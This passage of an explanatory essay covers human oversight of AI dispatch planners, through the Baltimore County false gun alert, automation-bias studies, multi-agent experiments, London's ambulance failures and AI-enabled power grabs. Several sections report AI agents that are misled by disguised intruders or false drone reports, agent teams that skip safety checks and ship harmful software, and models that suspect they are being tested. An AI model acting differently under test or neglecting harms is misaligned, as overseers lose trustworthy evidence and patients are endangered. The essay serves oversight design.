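At 7:17, the principal contacted the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The principal had opened the first text, followed its link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image, but had not noticed the cancellation. According to the complaint, she sent a screenshot to the officer's personal phone. At 7:19 she texted two district officials that the student "looks like he's armed".

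It was after school hours, so the resource officer called the local precinct. According to the complaint, he also sent the precinct the screenshot and told the principal he thought it showed a blue gun. She agreed, but added that it might not be one. At 7:21, a dispatcher sent officers to a "report of a suspicious person with a weapon". The description omitted her doubt and the fact that the report had started with software.

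The first officer arrived at 7:23. Eight officers, several with guns drawn, came in at least six cars, according to the lawsuit described in Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. They ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Allen told Griffin (2025), in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, that they found only the Doritos bag.

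Officers then gathered round the picture from the alert, and several concluded that the object looked more like a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. One officer thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

### Why the cancellation stopped nothing

The district's reviewers had the right image, enough time, and the authority to cancel, and they reached the right answer in two minutes. But their cancellation blocked only the official route from the software to the police. The principal still had a screenshot and could phone an officer she knew.

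According to the complaint, both text messages had reached ten or more people in the police department before the dispatcher sent anyone. The officers driving to the school had not seen the cancellation. County police said their officers responded appropriately "based on the information provided at the time". This is a fair defence of the officers' urgency, but it does not explain why others in the department had information that those officers needed and did not have.

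One weakness the inspector general found was that a user who zoomed in on the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation, so examining the evidence closely may have made the principal less likely to notice it. She told investigators that she learned of the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police.

District officials said administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but investigators couldn't verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. The investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings on the alerts and given no individual training. The inspector general also warned that the school system loses control over an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

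A principal who receives an alert "for awareness" sees what may be an armed student outside the school but has no official role in responding, though most people would want to do something. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025.

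Sending alerts to school staff only after validation would probably have prevented the Kenwood response. It would also delay the alert by a minute or two when there really is a gun, which could be very serious for the people in the building. An app that changes the status on the original alert from "under review" to "cancelled" avoids that delay, but the status has to stay visible when someone enlarges the picture, and screenshots of the alert won't update.

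*Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes changes later in the process, at police dispatch. Cancellations would go into the dispatch system automatically. Dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and would tell officers when a call came from an AI alert. These are good proposals whatever the court decides, but they only work if the dispatcher knows that a call started with an alert. A dispatcher could find out by asking every caller, "Did you see this yourself, or did someone send it to you?"

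The lawyers also want designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule needs an exception for new evidence. A principal who sees a student with a gun should call the police at once, even if reviewers cancelled an alert about that student five minutes earlier.

### When almost every alert is harmless

The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's staff between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the software's detections, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 detections required notifying the police.

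The lawsuit describes the same finding as a false-positive rate of over 99%. That overstates the rate, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert that needed police also didn't necessarily involve a gun. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an alert brought officers to another county school, where they relocated students, searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

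Such low rates make reviewing harder, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Frequent warnings can also make people less likely to act on them. Education Week (2022), citing a state legislative committee's findings, reported that lockdown alerts had become so common before the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, that some staff may not have realised the danger was real. Sending fewer false alerts reduces both this mistake and the one in Baltimore County, where the principal took a false alert seriously. Telling staff to trust alerts less may prevent the second mistake but cause the first.

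Reviewers can't help when the software doesn't flag a weapon. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running and failed to detect the gunman's weapon. No court has tested that claim yet.

### Experiments on people who check machines

Kenwood is a single case, and most of its reviewers' work left no public record. Experiments give a better idea of how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

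Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied automation bias in a simulated cockpit in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave some of their 80 student volunteers an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two thirds of the time, even though their other instruments were accurate and contradicted it.

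The students were novices, but an AI's errors can mislead even people trained to use it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They randomly divided the doctors into two groups and offered both a language model's advice on six written cases. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three. The group given the errors scored 73% for diagnosis, compared with 85% for the other group, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

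This is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained professionals. But both groups had advice, so the experiment can't show whether the doctors would have done better without any. It was also small, and a doctor with a real patient can order another test.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is the closest experiment to the Patriot crew's problem. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a hypothetical military scenario. After giving a first answer, many participants saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

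If soldiers behave like the study's participants, a short introductory course on an AI system could make them trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the study is better evidence about who tends to defer to AI than about how often a trained crew would.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from software or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm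 that had wrongly flagged families for benefit fraud, which may have made them more careful.

The Dutch results suggest that part of what people call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice. If so, replacing the planner with a confident human adviser wouldn't solve the problem. Such deference would also help explain the Kenwood resource officer's reaction to a screenshot from the principal.

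Reviewers can also fail to notice unfairness across many cases, because someone who sees one case at a time has little chance of spotting a pattern that only shows up over hundreds. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

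In the Kenwood case, Allen is Black and his family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software considers only the moving object and not a person's race. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for example because of lighting or skin tone. To rule that out, the district would have to compare false alerts across groups of students. A finding about the software also can't settle whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question Allen's grandfather raised.

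### Call workers who spotted bad scores

Human review worked better at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate, with help from software that predicts the risk to the child. For a time, a fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with the scores they should have seen. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

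The workers did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, and they judged such cases every day. The cockpit students also had accurate instruments to check against but had much less practice, so independent information probably helps most when the reviewer knows how to use it. Because the workers were making real decisions about families, the study is more relevant to a control room than most laboratory work. But it was not a randomised experiment, and although workers noticed many bad scores, it does not show that they corrected all of them.

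### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Some critics think that rules requiring human oversight do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that they make flawed systems look legitimate without correcting them. There is evidence that people are often unable to do the checking that such policies expect, yet an agency can still cite the human reviewer to justify using a system that would be unacceptable on its own. If the system fails, the agency can blame the reviewer.

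After the Kenwood incident, the school superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to alert people and let them look. Omnilert's *Experts share the value of AI security technology* quotes the inspector general saying in a radio interview that "this system works 100% of the time", and calls the balance between fast detection and human oversight an emerging best practice. The inspector general's written report was considerably more critical of what happened after the software raised the alert. A parent could reasonably object that the system includes the people and phones it relies on, and that it sent armed officers in response to a bag of Doritos.

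Supporters of human review can reply to Green that it can be designed and measured like anything else in a control room. The hotline workers caught many errors, and Kenwood's safety staff caught the error there. If reviewers fail because they have ten seconds per case, or because nobody reads their cancellations, an agency can fix those problems. Without a review step, the alert at 7:04 might have gone straight to the police, and so might thousands of other harmless alerts since 2023.

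Green doesn't oppose all human involvement, but would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and to let the public examine its case. That is compatible with the reply, and it rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. The remaining disagreement is mostly about rare and serious errors, for which evidence will always be limited. If one cancelled alert in a thousand still leads to an armed response, a district that cancels 2,000 alerts a year should expect two such encounters annually. But it could easily have none during a trial period and conclude that its review was sound.

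Better review also can't show whether the system is worth having. Baltimore County's three-year contract with Omnilert cost $2.6 million, and the county would have to weigh any guns found in time against the false alarms and whatever else the money could have bought.

### Measuring whether review works

The override rate, the share of the planner's proposals that reviewers reject, is the easiest measure to collect. A rate near zero is a warning sign, but it could also mean the planner is excellent. A high rate is not reassuring by itself either. In the port example, reviewers receive 224 cases a night, and the planner is wrong on 60 of them. The table compares careful reviewers with reviewers who reject 60 cases at random.

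| | Careful reviewers | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 27% | 27% |
| Planner's mistakes caught | 54 | About 16 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 6 | About 44 |
| Planner's mistakes approved | 6 | About 44 |

The override rate is identical, so the port has to find out later which proposals were right. If a manager sets a target for overrides, reviewers will probably meet it, perhaps by rejecting proposals in the cases where that is easiest.

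Time per case can reveal when reviewers could not have read what they approved. If a case includes a 40-second video and the reviewer approves it after five seconds, the reviewer did not watch the whole video. But an average can hide the important cases. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each easy case and ten seconds on each hard one averages about three minutes if the two are equally common. Software also usually records how long a window was open, not whether anyone was looking at it. Longer reviews are not always better, either. The Kenwood safety staff reached the right answer in under two minutes.

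To measure the planner's influence on its reviewers, an agency can have some reviewers judge cases blind, without seeing the planner's answer, while others see it as usual. If blind reviewers agree with the planner on 80% of cases and informed reviewers on 95%, seeing the answer raises agreement by about 15 percentage points. Some of that influence may be good, because the planner may have information the reviewers lack. The agency should look separately at the cases where the planner turned out to be wrong.

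Automation bias can greatly reduce a reviewer's accuracy. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. An agency that reported only overall accuracy would miss most of this drop if the suggestions were usually correct.

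Blind and informed reviewers can agree and both be wrong, for example by taking the same blurred bag for a gun. Blind reviewers also must not know the outcome. The Kenwood officers who thought the picture looked like a bag had already searched Allen and found no weapon, so their judgement is weak evidence of what they would have thought at 7:17.

An agency can measure reviewers' accuracy directly by planting test cases to which it already knows the right answer. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. A control room could insert old false alerts and see how many its staff reject. It needs many test cases, because a reviewer who gets 18 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

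Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests and be careful only during them. If the agency concentrates its tests in one week a year, the unusual number of planted errors could also make reviewers more alert than they are on an ordinary night, as the luggage experiment suggests. Spreading a few planted errors evenly over the year avoids this. The planted cases will still include only mistakes that someone thought of, so the agency should keep adding new ones from real incidents.

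All of these measures cover only the review itself, so Kenwood's safety staff could have received top marks on 20 October. A school district should therefore also run drills that test what happens after the review. It could issue a test alert, have the safety team cancel it, and then have a principal who hasn't seen the cancellation call the resource officer and send a screenshot. The dispatcher then has to find the cancellation, and the district can record whether anyone finds it and how long that takes. The dispatcher must know how to recognise a drill before any officer leaves.

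## Choosing between one planner and several

Careful review can catch a planner's mistakes, but the more the planner controls, the further an uncaught mistake can spread. Suppose a ferry catches fire in a city harbour at rush hour. Passengers are in the water, smoke is drifting across a main road, and the fire service, coastguard, ambulance service and police all have crews and drones nearby.

With one planner, the same software directs all the drones, so it can move the police drone from traffic duty to searching for swimmers without police approval.

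In a hierarchy, a central planner divides crews and drones among areas, and a local planner in each area decides which crew goes where. The central planner can overrule the local ones.

A federated arrangement has several planners, each under its own agency's authority. They exchange requests but can't command one another, so the coastguard's planner can request the police drone and the police planner can reject the request.

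When human dispatchers share data, everyone sees the ferry, the swimmers and the drone on one map, but someone has to make a phone call to move anything.

The table gives a rough judgement of each arrangement.

| | One planner | Hierarchy | Federated arrangement | Dispatchers with shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Can weigh every need at once | Good within an area, weaker at its edges | Depends on the rule for settling requests | Depends on people talking to each other |
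| Speed | Fastest if its data are right | Fast within an area | Slower when agencies must agree | Slowest for routine calls |
| Local knowledge | Only what reaches the database | Area staff can add theirs | Each agency keeps its own | Strongest |
| Spread of errors | Everywhere at once | Often stops at the area's edge | Often stops at one agency | Often stops at one desk, unless the map is wrong |
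| Resistance to attack | One target controls everything | The centre is still a valuable target | Several targets, but more links to attack | People may notice something odd, but the map is a target |
| Ease of stopping | One switch, but every service needs a replacement at once | Area by area | Agency by agency | Staff are already doing the work |

### One agent for everyone or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of central and separate planning. It reports on 77 simulated scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource. In some runs, a single AI coordinator acted for everyone. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The coordinator got better results for the group in all four settings.

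A simulated clinic is the setting most like a dispatch room. Its calendar is already full when urgent patients start to call. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine patient's appointment, then rebook and notify that patient. With the model GPT-5.6-sol, the coordinator succeeded in 93% of cases and the team in 57% when each urgent patient's details arrived over several calls. When each patient gave all the details in one call, the success rates were nearly equal, at 97% and 93%.

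For that model, most of the coordinator's advantage came from having the facts in one place. Claude Opus 5's team trailed the coordinator by 12 to 14 percentage points whether or not the details were scattered. In 80% of the cases the team missed when details were scattered, at least one agent eventually had all the facts, but the patient still didn't get an appointment in time.

In another setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while the team achieved 30%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

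Several fixes improved teams' results without putting one planner in charge. In a simulated software project with a deadline, the Opus 5 team achieved 81% of the best possible value and the coordinator achieved 92%. Once every agent knew the manager's order of priorities, the team reached about 97% without a leader. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. However, the coordinator did not get those instructions and might have improved too.

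Shared records also helped. With most models, clinic teams whose agents could all read and write patient notes but couldn't message each other did at least as well as the messaging teams. This is encouraging for dispatchers with a shared map, although human dispatchers may use shared notes differently than the agents did.

One failure among agents placing group orders resembles the missed cancellation at Kenwood High School. The message that mattered had nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but that agent had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. The check fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 46% for rerunning them without it. Dispatch software could apply a similar check before it sends a crew, if reading the messages takes only a moment.

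### Nobody in charge of the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers.

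With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. An agency therefore can't use tests of one agent, or even tests of the same team on another task, to predict how a team of agents will behave.

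The likely cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the recommender.

Peer review and group chat didn't reliably help. Making one programmer the safety lead, with power to change anyone's code, helped with most models. Combining the safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable fix and brought the team's sepsis results back into the single agent's range.

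This is only partly an argument for concentration, because the team already had a central manager handing out the work but nobody responsible for checking the result. A city that gave one planner every dispatch decision could have the same problem if one contractor tested the fire detection, another tested the routing, and nobody tested whether engines reached fires. The safety scores also leave out the money that the teams' more selective software saved. All five models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

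Central checking seems to limit errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4. But the best structure depended on the task. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 81% better on financial analysis to 70% worse on planning with many dependent steps. Every type of team did worse than a single agent on that planning task. Dispatch also involves a lot of planning, so this result favours one planner, though the planning test was a game.

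### An auction beat a commander

Separate agents did better than a single planner in a simulated drone battle. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) gave four drones 40 seconds to keep two or four intruders out of a protected area. In one version, a language model on a commander drone assigned every task. In another, each drone's model influenced its bids for tasks, and an auction program settled any clashes. In a third, the drones made similar bids, but each took its top-ranked task without an auction.

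Intruders got through in 32% of runs against the commander, 29% against the independent drones and 15% against the auction team. With a perfect network, two or more independent drones were working on the same task in 68% of checks, which never happened in the auction team.

Poor communications hurt the commander most. When the drones had a short radio range, only 61% of the commander's orders to change task arrived and breaches rose by 18 percentage points under it, while the auction team did about as well as before. When one compromised drone reported false positions, breaches rose by 12 points for the commander and 5 for the auction team, but both estimates are consistent with no effect.

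Some of the commander's trouble came from a weak model, which almost never sent a drone to look for intruders that nobody had seen. With a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, intruders got past the commander in 8 of 60 runs on a perfect network, down from 15, and in 4 of 60 with false reports, down from 22.

The auction is similar to a federated arrangement with a binding rule for settling clashes. It suggests that agencies can keep separate planners and still avoid sending two drones to the same place, if they agree beforehand who gives way. Such a rule will be harder to establish between a police force and a coastguard than among four identical drones with a common goal.

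### How far these tests resemble a control room

None of these experiments included human dispatchers, so they can't show whether a planner does better than a good control room with a shared map. They were also small. The largest simulated clinic had 52 agents, while a big city's ambulance service takes thousands of calls a day.

The drone simulation paused whenever a language model was generating an answer, which typically took 2.0 seconds for the weaker model and 5.7 for the stronger one. Those are long delays in a 40-second attack. The simulated drones also detected every intruder in their field of view, unlike real drones flying through smoke or rain.

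How the agents failed probably generalizes better than the percentages. Dispatchers also leave messages unread, send two crews to one incident, and assume that a colleague has checked something. The percentages may not hold for the next model, since a stronger model cut the commander's breaches under false reports by about four fifths.

### One error, one target, one objective

A central planner's mistaken belief can affect every agent it directs. *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of robot teams, describes a central planner that misjudged how much of a job was finished. All its robots stood idle, and the search for a missing object started late.

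Suppose ten districts each have a planner that fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, at least one district's planner fails on about 10% of days, but its neighbours can nearly always help. If the districts instead share one planner with the same failure rate, all ten lose it together on 1% of days. The average number of failures per district is the same in both cases, but the shared planner is much more dangerous if districts depend on their neighbours in an emergency.

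Separate planners can still fail together, particularly if they use the same model. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents running the same model chose where to send requests. Each group could complete up to eight jobs by splitting its requests between two places. When all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, they tended to react the same way, and none of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs. When each agent received a different number, nine groups completed all eight.

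A single planner gives an attacker one target that controls every responder. The attacker may be able to mislead the planner without breaking into it. When Ullah and colleagues showed the drones' models pictures of intruders disguised as birds, the GPT-6.1 Sol commander left intruders unpursued in 61% of its decisions about them, up from 16%. The auction team using the same model was fooled about as often, so having several planners did not help. A one-sentence warning about disguises reduced the commander's figure to 25% and the auction team's to zero. Central control would make it easier to add such a warning everywhere at once.

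The third objection to a single planner is that agencies have different duties. The ambulance service wants the police drone over the harbour to find swimmers, while the police want it over the road to prevent a crash. A single planner needs a formula that ranks these uses in advance. In a federated arrangement, the police can refuse the request, and there is a record of the disagreement. But a swimmer may drown while the planners negotiate, and somebody has to set priorities under any arrangement. An elected authority could debate and publish a formula, which might be fairer than letting the most insistent dispatcher decide.

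Federated planners may also exchange requests faster than people can follow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

An agency can sensibly start by having one planner make its closely linked decisions, as in the warehouse example. Between agencies, requests seem safer than commands, with a rule agreed in advance for emergencies that leave no time to argue. Armed forces under one commander have more reason to choose a hierarchy, but their local planners must be able to keep working when an enemy jams the radio. The case for one planner across several agencies is weaker, and the risks of dependence on one vendor and abuse by insiders weaken it further.

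### London changes everything at once

Before London's ambulance control room was computerised, call-takers wrote the details of each call on a paper form, which a conveyor belt carried to a collection point. A colleague then passed the form to the allocator for the north-east, north-west or south of the city, who chose an ambulance using notes on each vehicle's position and status. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) calls this method inefficient, and everyone who gave evidence wanted technology to improve it.

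The new system tracked ambulances automatically and proposed one for each call. If the computer found an ambulance within 11 minutes of the incident, the call-taker could accept the proposal and send that ambulance. Otherwise, a specialist allocator had to choose. The rule for involving the allocator relied on the same vehicle positions as the proposal, so if those positions wrongly placed an ambulance nearby, the rule did not require the allocator to be involved.

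Managers had planned to introduce all of this in one step on 8 January 1992. Most of the suppliers they met questioned the timetable, but the service told them it was not negotiable. The software wasn't ready in January, so the service brought in parts of it over the next nine months while programmers kept changing it.

At 7 am on 26 October 1992, the service made all the remaining changes at once. Staff worked in a rearranged room without paper records. They covered the whole of London together instead of in three divisions, and they used only the computer's proposals. The list of known faults still had 81 entries, 46 of which the service itself had graded as serious enough to affect patients.

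The system needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Radio blackspots, overloaded channels and faulty equipment made that impossible. Crews also sometimes pressed the wrong status button or took a different vehicle from the one the computer had chosen. Allocators had previously corrected such errors, but now they sat apart from the radio operators, and everyone had instructions to keep voice contact to a minimum.

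As the morning got busier, errors caused more errors. An ambulance with an out-of-date record appeared to be busy or somewhere else, so the computer sent one from further away or sent two to the same patient, which left fewer for the next call. Incidents that crews had already dealt with went back on the waiting list. The computer produced a warning for each inconsistency, and warnings that staff hadn't dealt with produced more warnings. The lists grew until entries scrolled off the screen, and the computers slowed down. Waiting patients rang again, which tied up the call-takers. Frustrated crews probably became less careful with the buttons, so the computer had wrong records for even more ambulances.

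Average ringing times peaked at around ten minutes that day. The computer "did what it had been designed to do", according to the inquiry, and hadn't crashed. Demand wasn't exceptional, since the service carried fewer emergency patients on 26 and 27 October than on an average day that month. The Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, first told MPs that there had been too many calls, but in February 1993 she admitted that this was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 1993).

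The number of deaths is disputed. Media coverage suggested that the breakdown might have led to 20 deaths, and NUPE, a union, said that the untested computer had "directly led to patients dying". The inquiry reported that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for any death, though this doesn't prove that the delays killed nobody.

It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to concentration. London-wide working was only one of eight relevant changes on 26 October that the inquiry listed. The inquiry found the general idea of automatic dispatch sound, but it doubted that London-wide working had proven benefits and thought it unlikely that human operators could control an area that large without dividing it.

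### A backup that nobody had tried

A fallback is what takes over when a planner fails or someone switches it off. On 27 October, London's fallback was to use computers to take calls and print the details, while people chose the ambulances. This worked reasonably well for a week.

Shortly after 2 am on 4 November, the computers slowed down and then locked up. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time the system sent an ambulance, and the memory eventually ran out. A backup computer was meant to take over, but the contractor had set it up only for the paperless system. Nobody had tested what would happen if the main computer failed while the service was using printers as a stopgap. Staff listened to the call recordings to make sure they hadn't missed anyone, then went back entirely to paper. According to the inquiry for the South West Thames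 Regional Health Authority, the disruption was small because few people call at that hour.

The service's dispatch system failed at a worse time in 2017, at 00:30 on New Year's Day, the busiest night of the year. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the failure to an upgrade 18 months earlier, which had stopped a database's recycle bin from emptying properly. As in November 1992, a small software fault had slowly used up the computer's resources.

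Since 1992, the service had learned to train its staff regularly on a paper system that ranked patients the same way as the computer, and it had brought in extra clinicians for the night. But paper was too slow for New Year's Day, when the service usually gets more than 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 am, over three times the normal number. Neighbouring ambulance services were busy too and could offer only limited help, so other agencies answered 494 calls. The computer was available again within 90 minutes, but entering the paper records and getting back to normal took another four hours.

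One patient who died may have waited longer for treatment because of the outage and the number of calls. The service's report does not comment on whether the delay affected the patient's condition, because the inquest was still pending when the report was published.

The service had not applied other lessons. Reviewers found irregular maintenance, too little testing of disaster recovery and poor oversight by the board. Between December 2013 and November 2016 the system had ten unplanned outages. The service also switched it off five times to test its fallback, but all five tests were in 2014 and 2015.

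In April 2017, staff went back to paper for one night to install overdue updates. The updates failed because the service and its supplier had not tested them adequately, and the control room stayed on paper until 13:30. This time there were no measurable delays in answering calls or sending ambulances, mostly because there were fewer calls. A fallback that passes a test on a quiet night may therefore still fail on a busy one.

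### Giving a planner authority in stages

The 1993 inquiry recommended starting again in phases, taking up to four years. Computers would first take calls, then give human allocators reliable vehicle positions, and only then suggest ambulances. Call-takers could act on those suggestions once everyone had confidence in them. A similar order would suit a modern planner. The stages below are for an imaginary fire and rescue service.

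| Stage | What the planner may do | What the service should check before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Make proposals that dispatchers don't see | Who was right when the planner and the dispatcher disagreed |
| Advice in one district | Show its proposals to dispatchers | Whether dispatchers still reject bad ones |
| Small actions in one district | Move idle drones by itself | Whether other districts lose cover |
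| Larger actions in one district | Send the first crew to routine calls | Response times for every type of call, including those it doesn't handle |
| More districts | Do the same in one new district at a time | Whether the fallback can still handle the busiest night |

In the silent trial, the planner runs alongside the existing staff without authority. If it agrees with dispatchers on 900 of 1,000 calls, reviewers should concentrate on the other 100, without knowing which choice was the planner's. They should also sample the 900, in case the planner and the dispatchers were both wrong.

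London's worst problem was that the computer's bad choices helped to spoil its own data. A silent trial can't reproduce this, because the dispatchers make the choices and keep correcting the records. The service should also test the planner in a simulator, for example by freezing the positions of 10% of the vehicles and delaying some status messages, to see whether the planner recovers or gets steadily worse. The inquiry found no evidence that London's service had ever run an automated test with such faults.

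If the planner is a language model, good behaviour in any of these trials is weaker evidence than it seems, because recent models often suspect they are being tested.

After the trial, the service should extend the planner's authority one area or one action at a time. If response times then get worse, the cause is fairly clear and the change is easy to undo. Moving an idle drone is a good first action because a dispatcher can send it back. If the planner is better, extending its authority gradually means it helps fewer people in the meantime, so the service should set a date for each decision to keep the trial from continuing for years.

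Rehearsals of the fallback should use the system exactly as it currently runs and simulate the busiest night. In London, an ordinary night brings about two calls a minute and New Year's Day about seven. A control room that can handle three calls a minute using paper records would keep up on an ordinary night but fall behind by 240 calls an hour on New Year's Day. Each rehearsal should continue until staff have entered all the paper records into the system, since in 2017 that took longer than the repair. Like reviewers, dispatchers need regular practice without the planner.

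Finally, the service should write down the conditions for withdrawing authority before it grants any. It might withdraw authority if 5% of vehicles have not reported their position for two minutes, or if the list of unresolved warnings grows for ten minutes in a row. These numbers are illustrations, and the service should use the trial to set better ones. If the limits are too strict, staff will keep switching to a slower method for no reason.

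The duty supervisor must be able to withdraw the planner's authority, in whole or in part, without asking the managers who introduced the planner. For example, the planner could lose the power to send crews but continue to make suggestions, unless the problem is with its data.

Someone outside the project should decide when to give the authority back. In 1992, London's ambulance board repeatedly accepted its executives' assurances that they were fixing the problems, and never commissioned a full independent review.

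## Limiting the power of those who control the planner

London's ambulance managers were careless with their new system, but they wanted it to get ambulances to patients. Someone who controls a planner may want to use it for something else, such as watching critics or staying in office after losing an election. Staged trials and a good fallback do little to prevent such misuse, because the planner may be working exactly as its controller intends.

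### Fewer people to refuse an order

The political argument against concentration is that whoever controls the planner faces fewer checks. Rulers have always needed many people to use force on their behalf, and some of those people refuse or report unlawful orders. A planner that directs machines and staff reduces the number of people needed, which leaves fewer who might refuse such orders or report them.

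*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It warns that a small group, or even one person, could use such AI to seize power, possibly in an established democracy. According to the paper's summary, even dictators now rely on soldiers for force and on civil servants to run the government. A dispatch planner is far less capable than the systems the paper considers, but it can already reduce the number of subordinates a leader has to persuade.

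*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower process that can happen without anyone plotting it. As AI takes over more work, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. For example, a police force that patrols with drones recruits fewer officers from the districts it patrols, so residents lose one way of influencing it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters for Kulveit and colleagues' larger conclusion that the loss of human influence could end in an existential catastrophe, but it matters less for policing, because a police force could replace some patrols with drones already on sale.

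### Do people really refuse?

Some kinds of coercion take more people than others. Occupying a city takes thousands of soldiers. Surveillance takes far fewer people, and did long before AI, because a few analysts with access to phone records can track many people.

Soldiers and police do sometimes hold back. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

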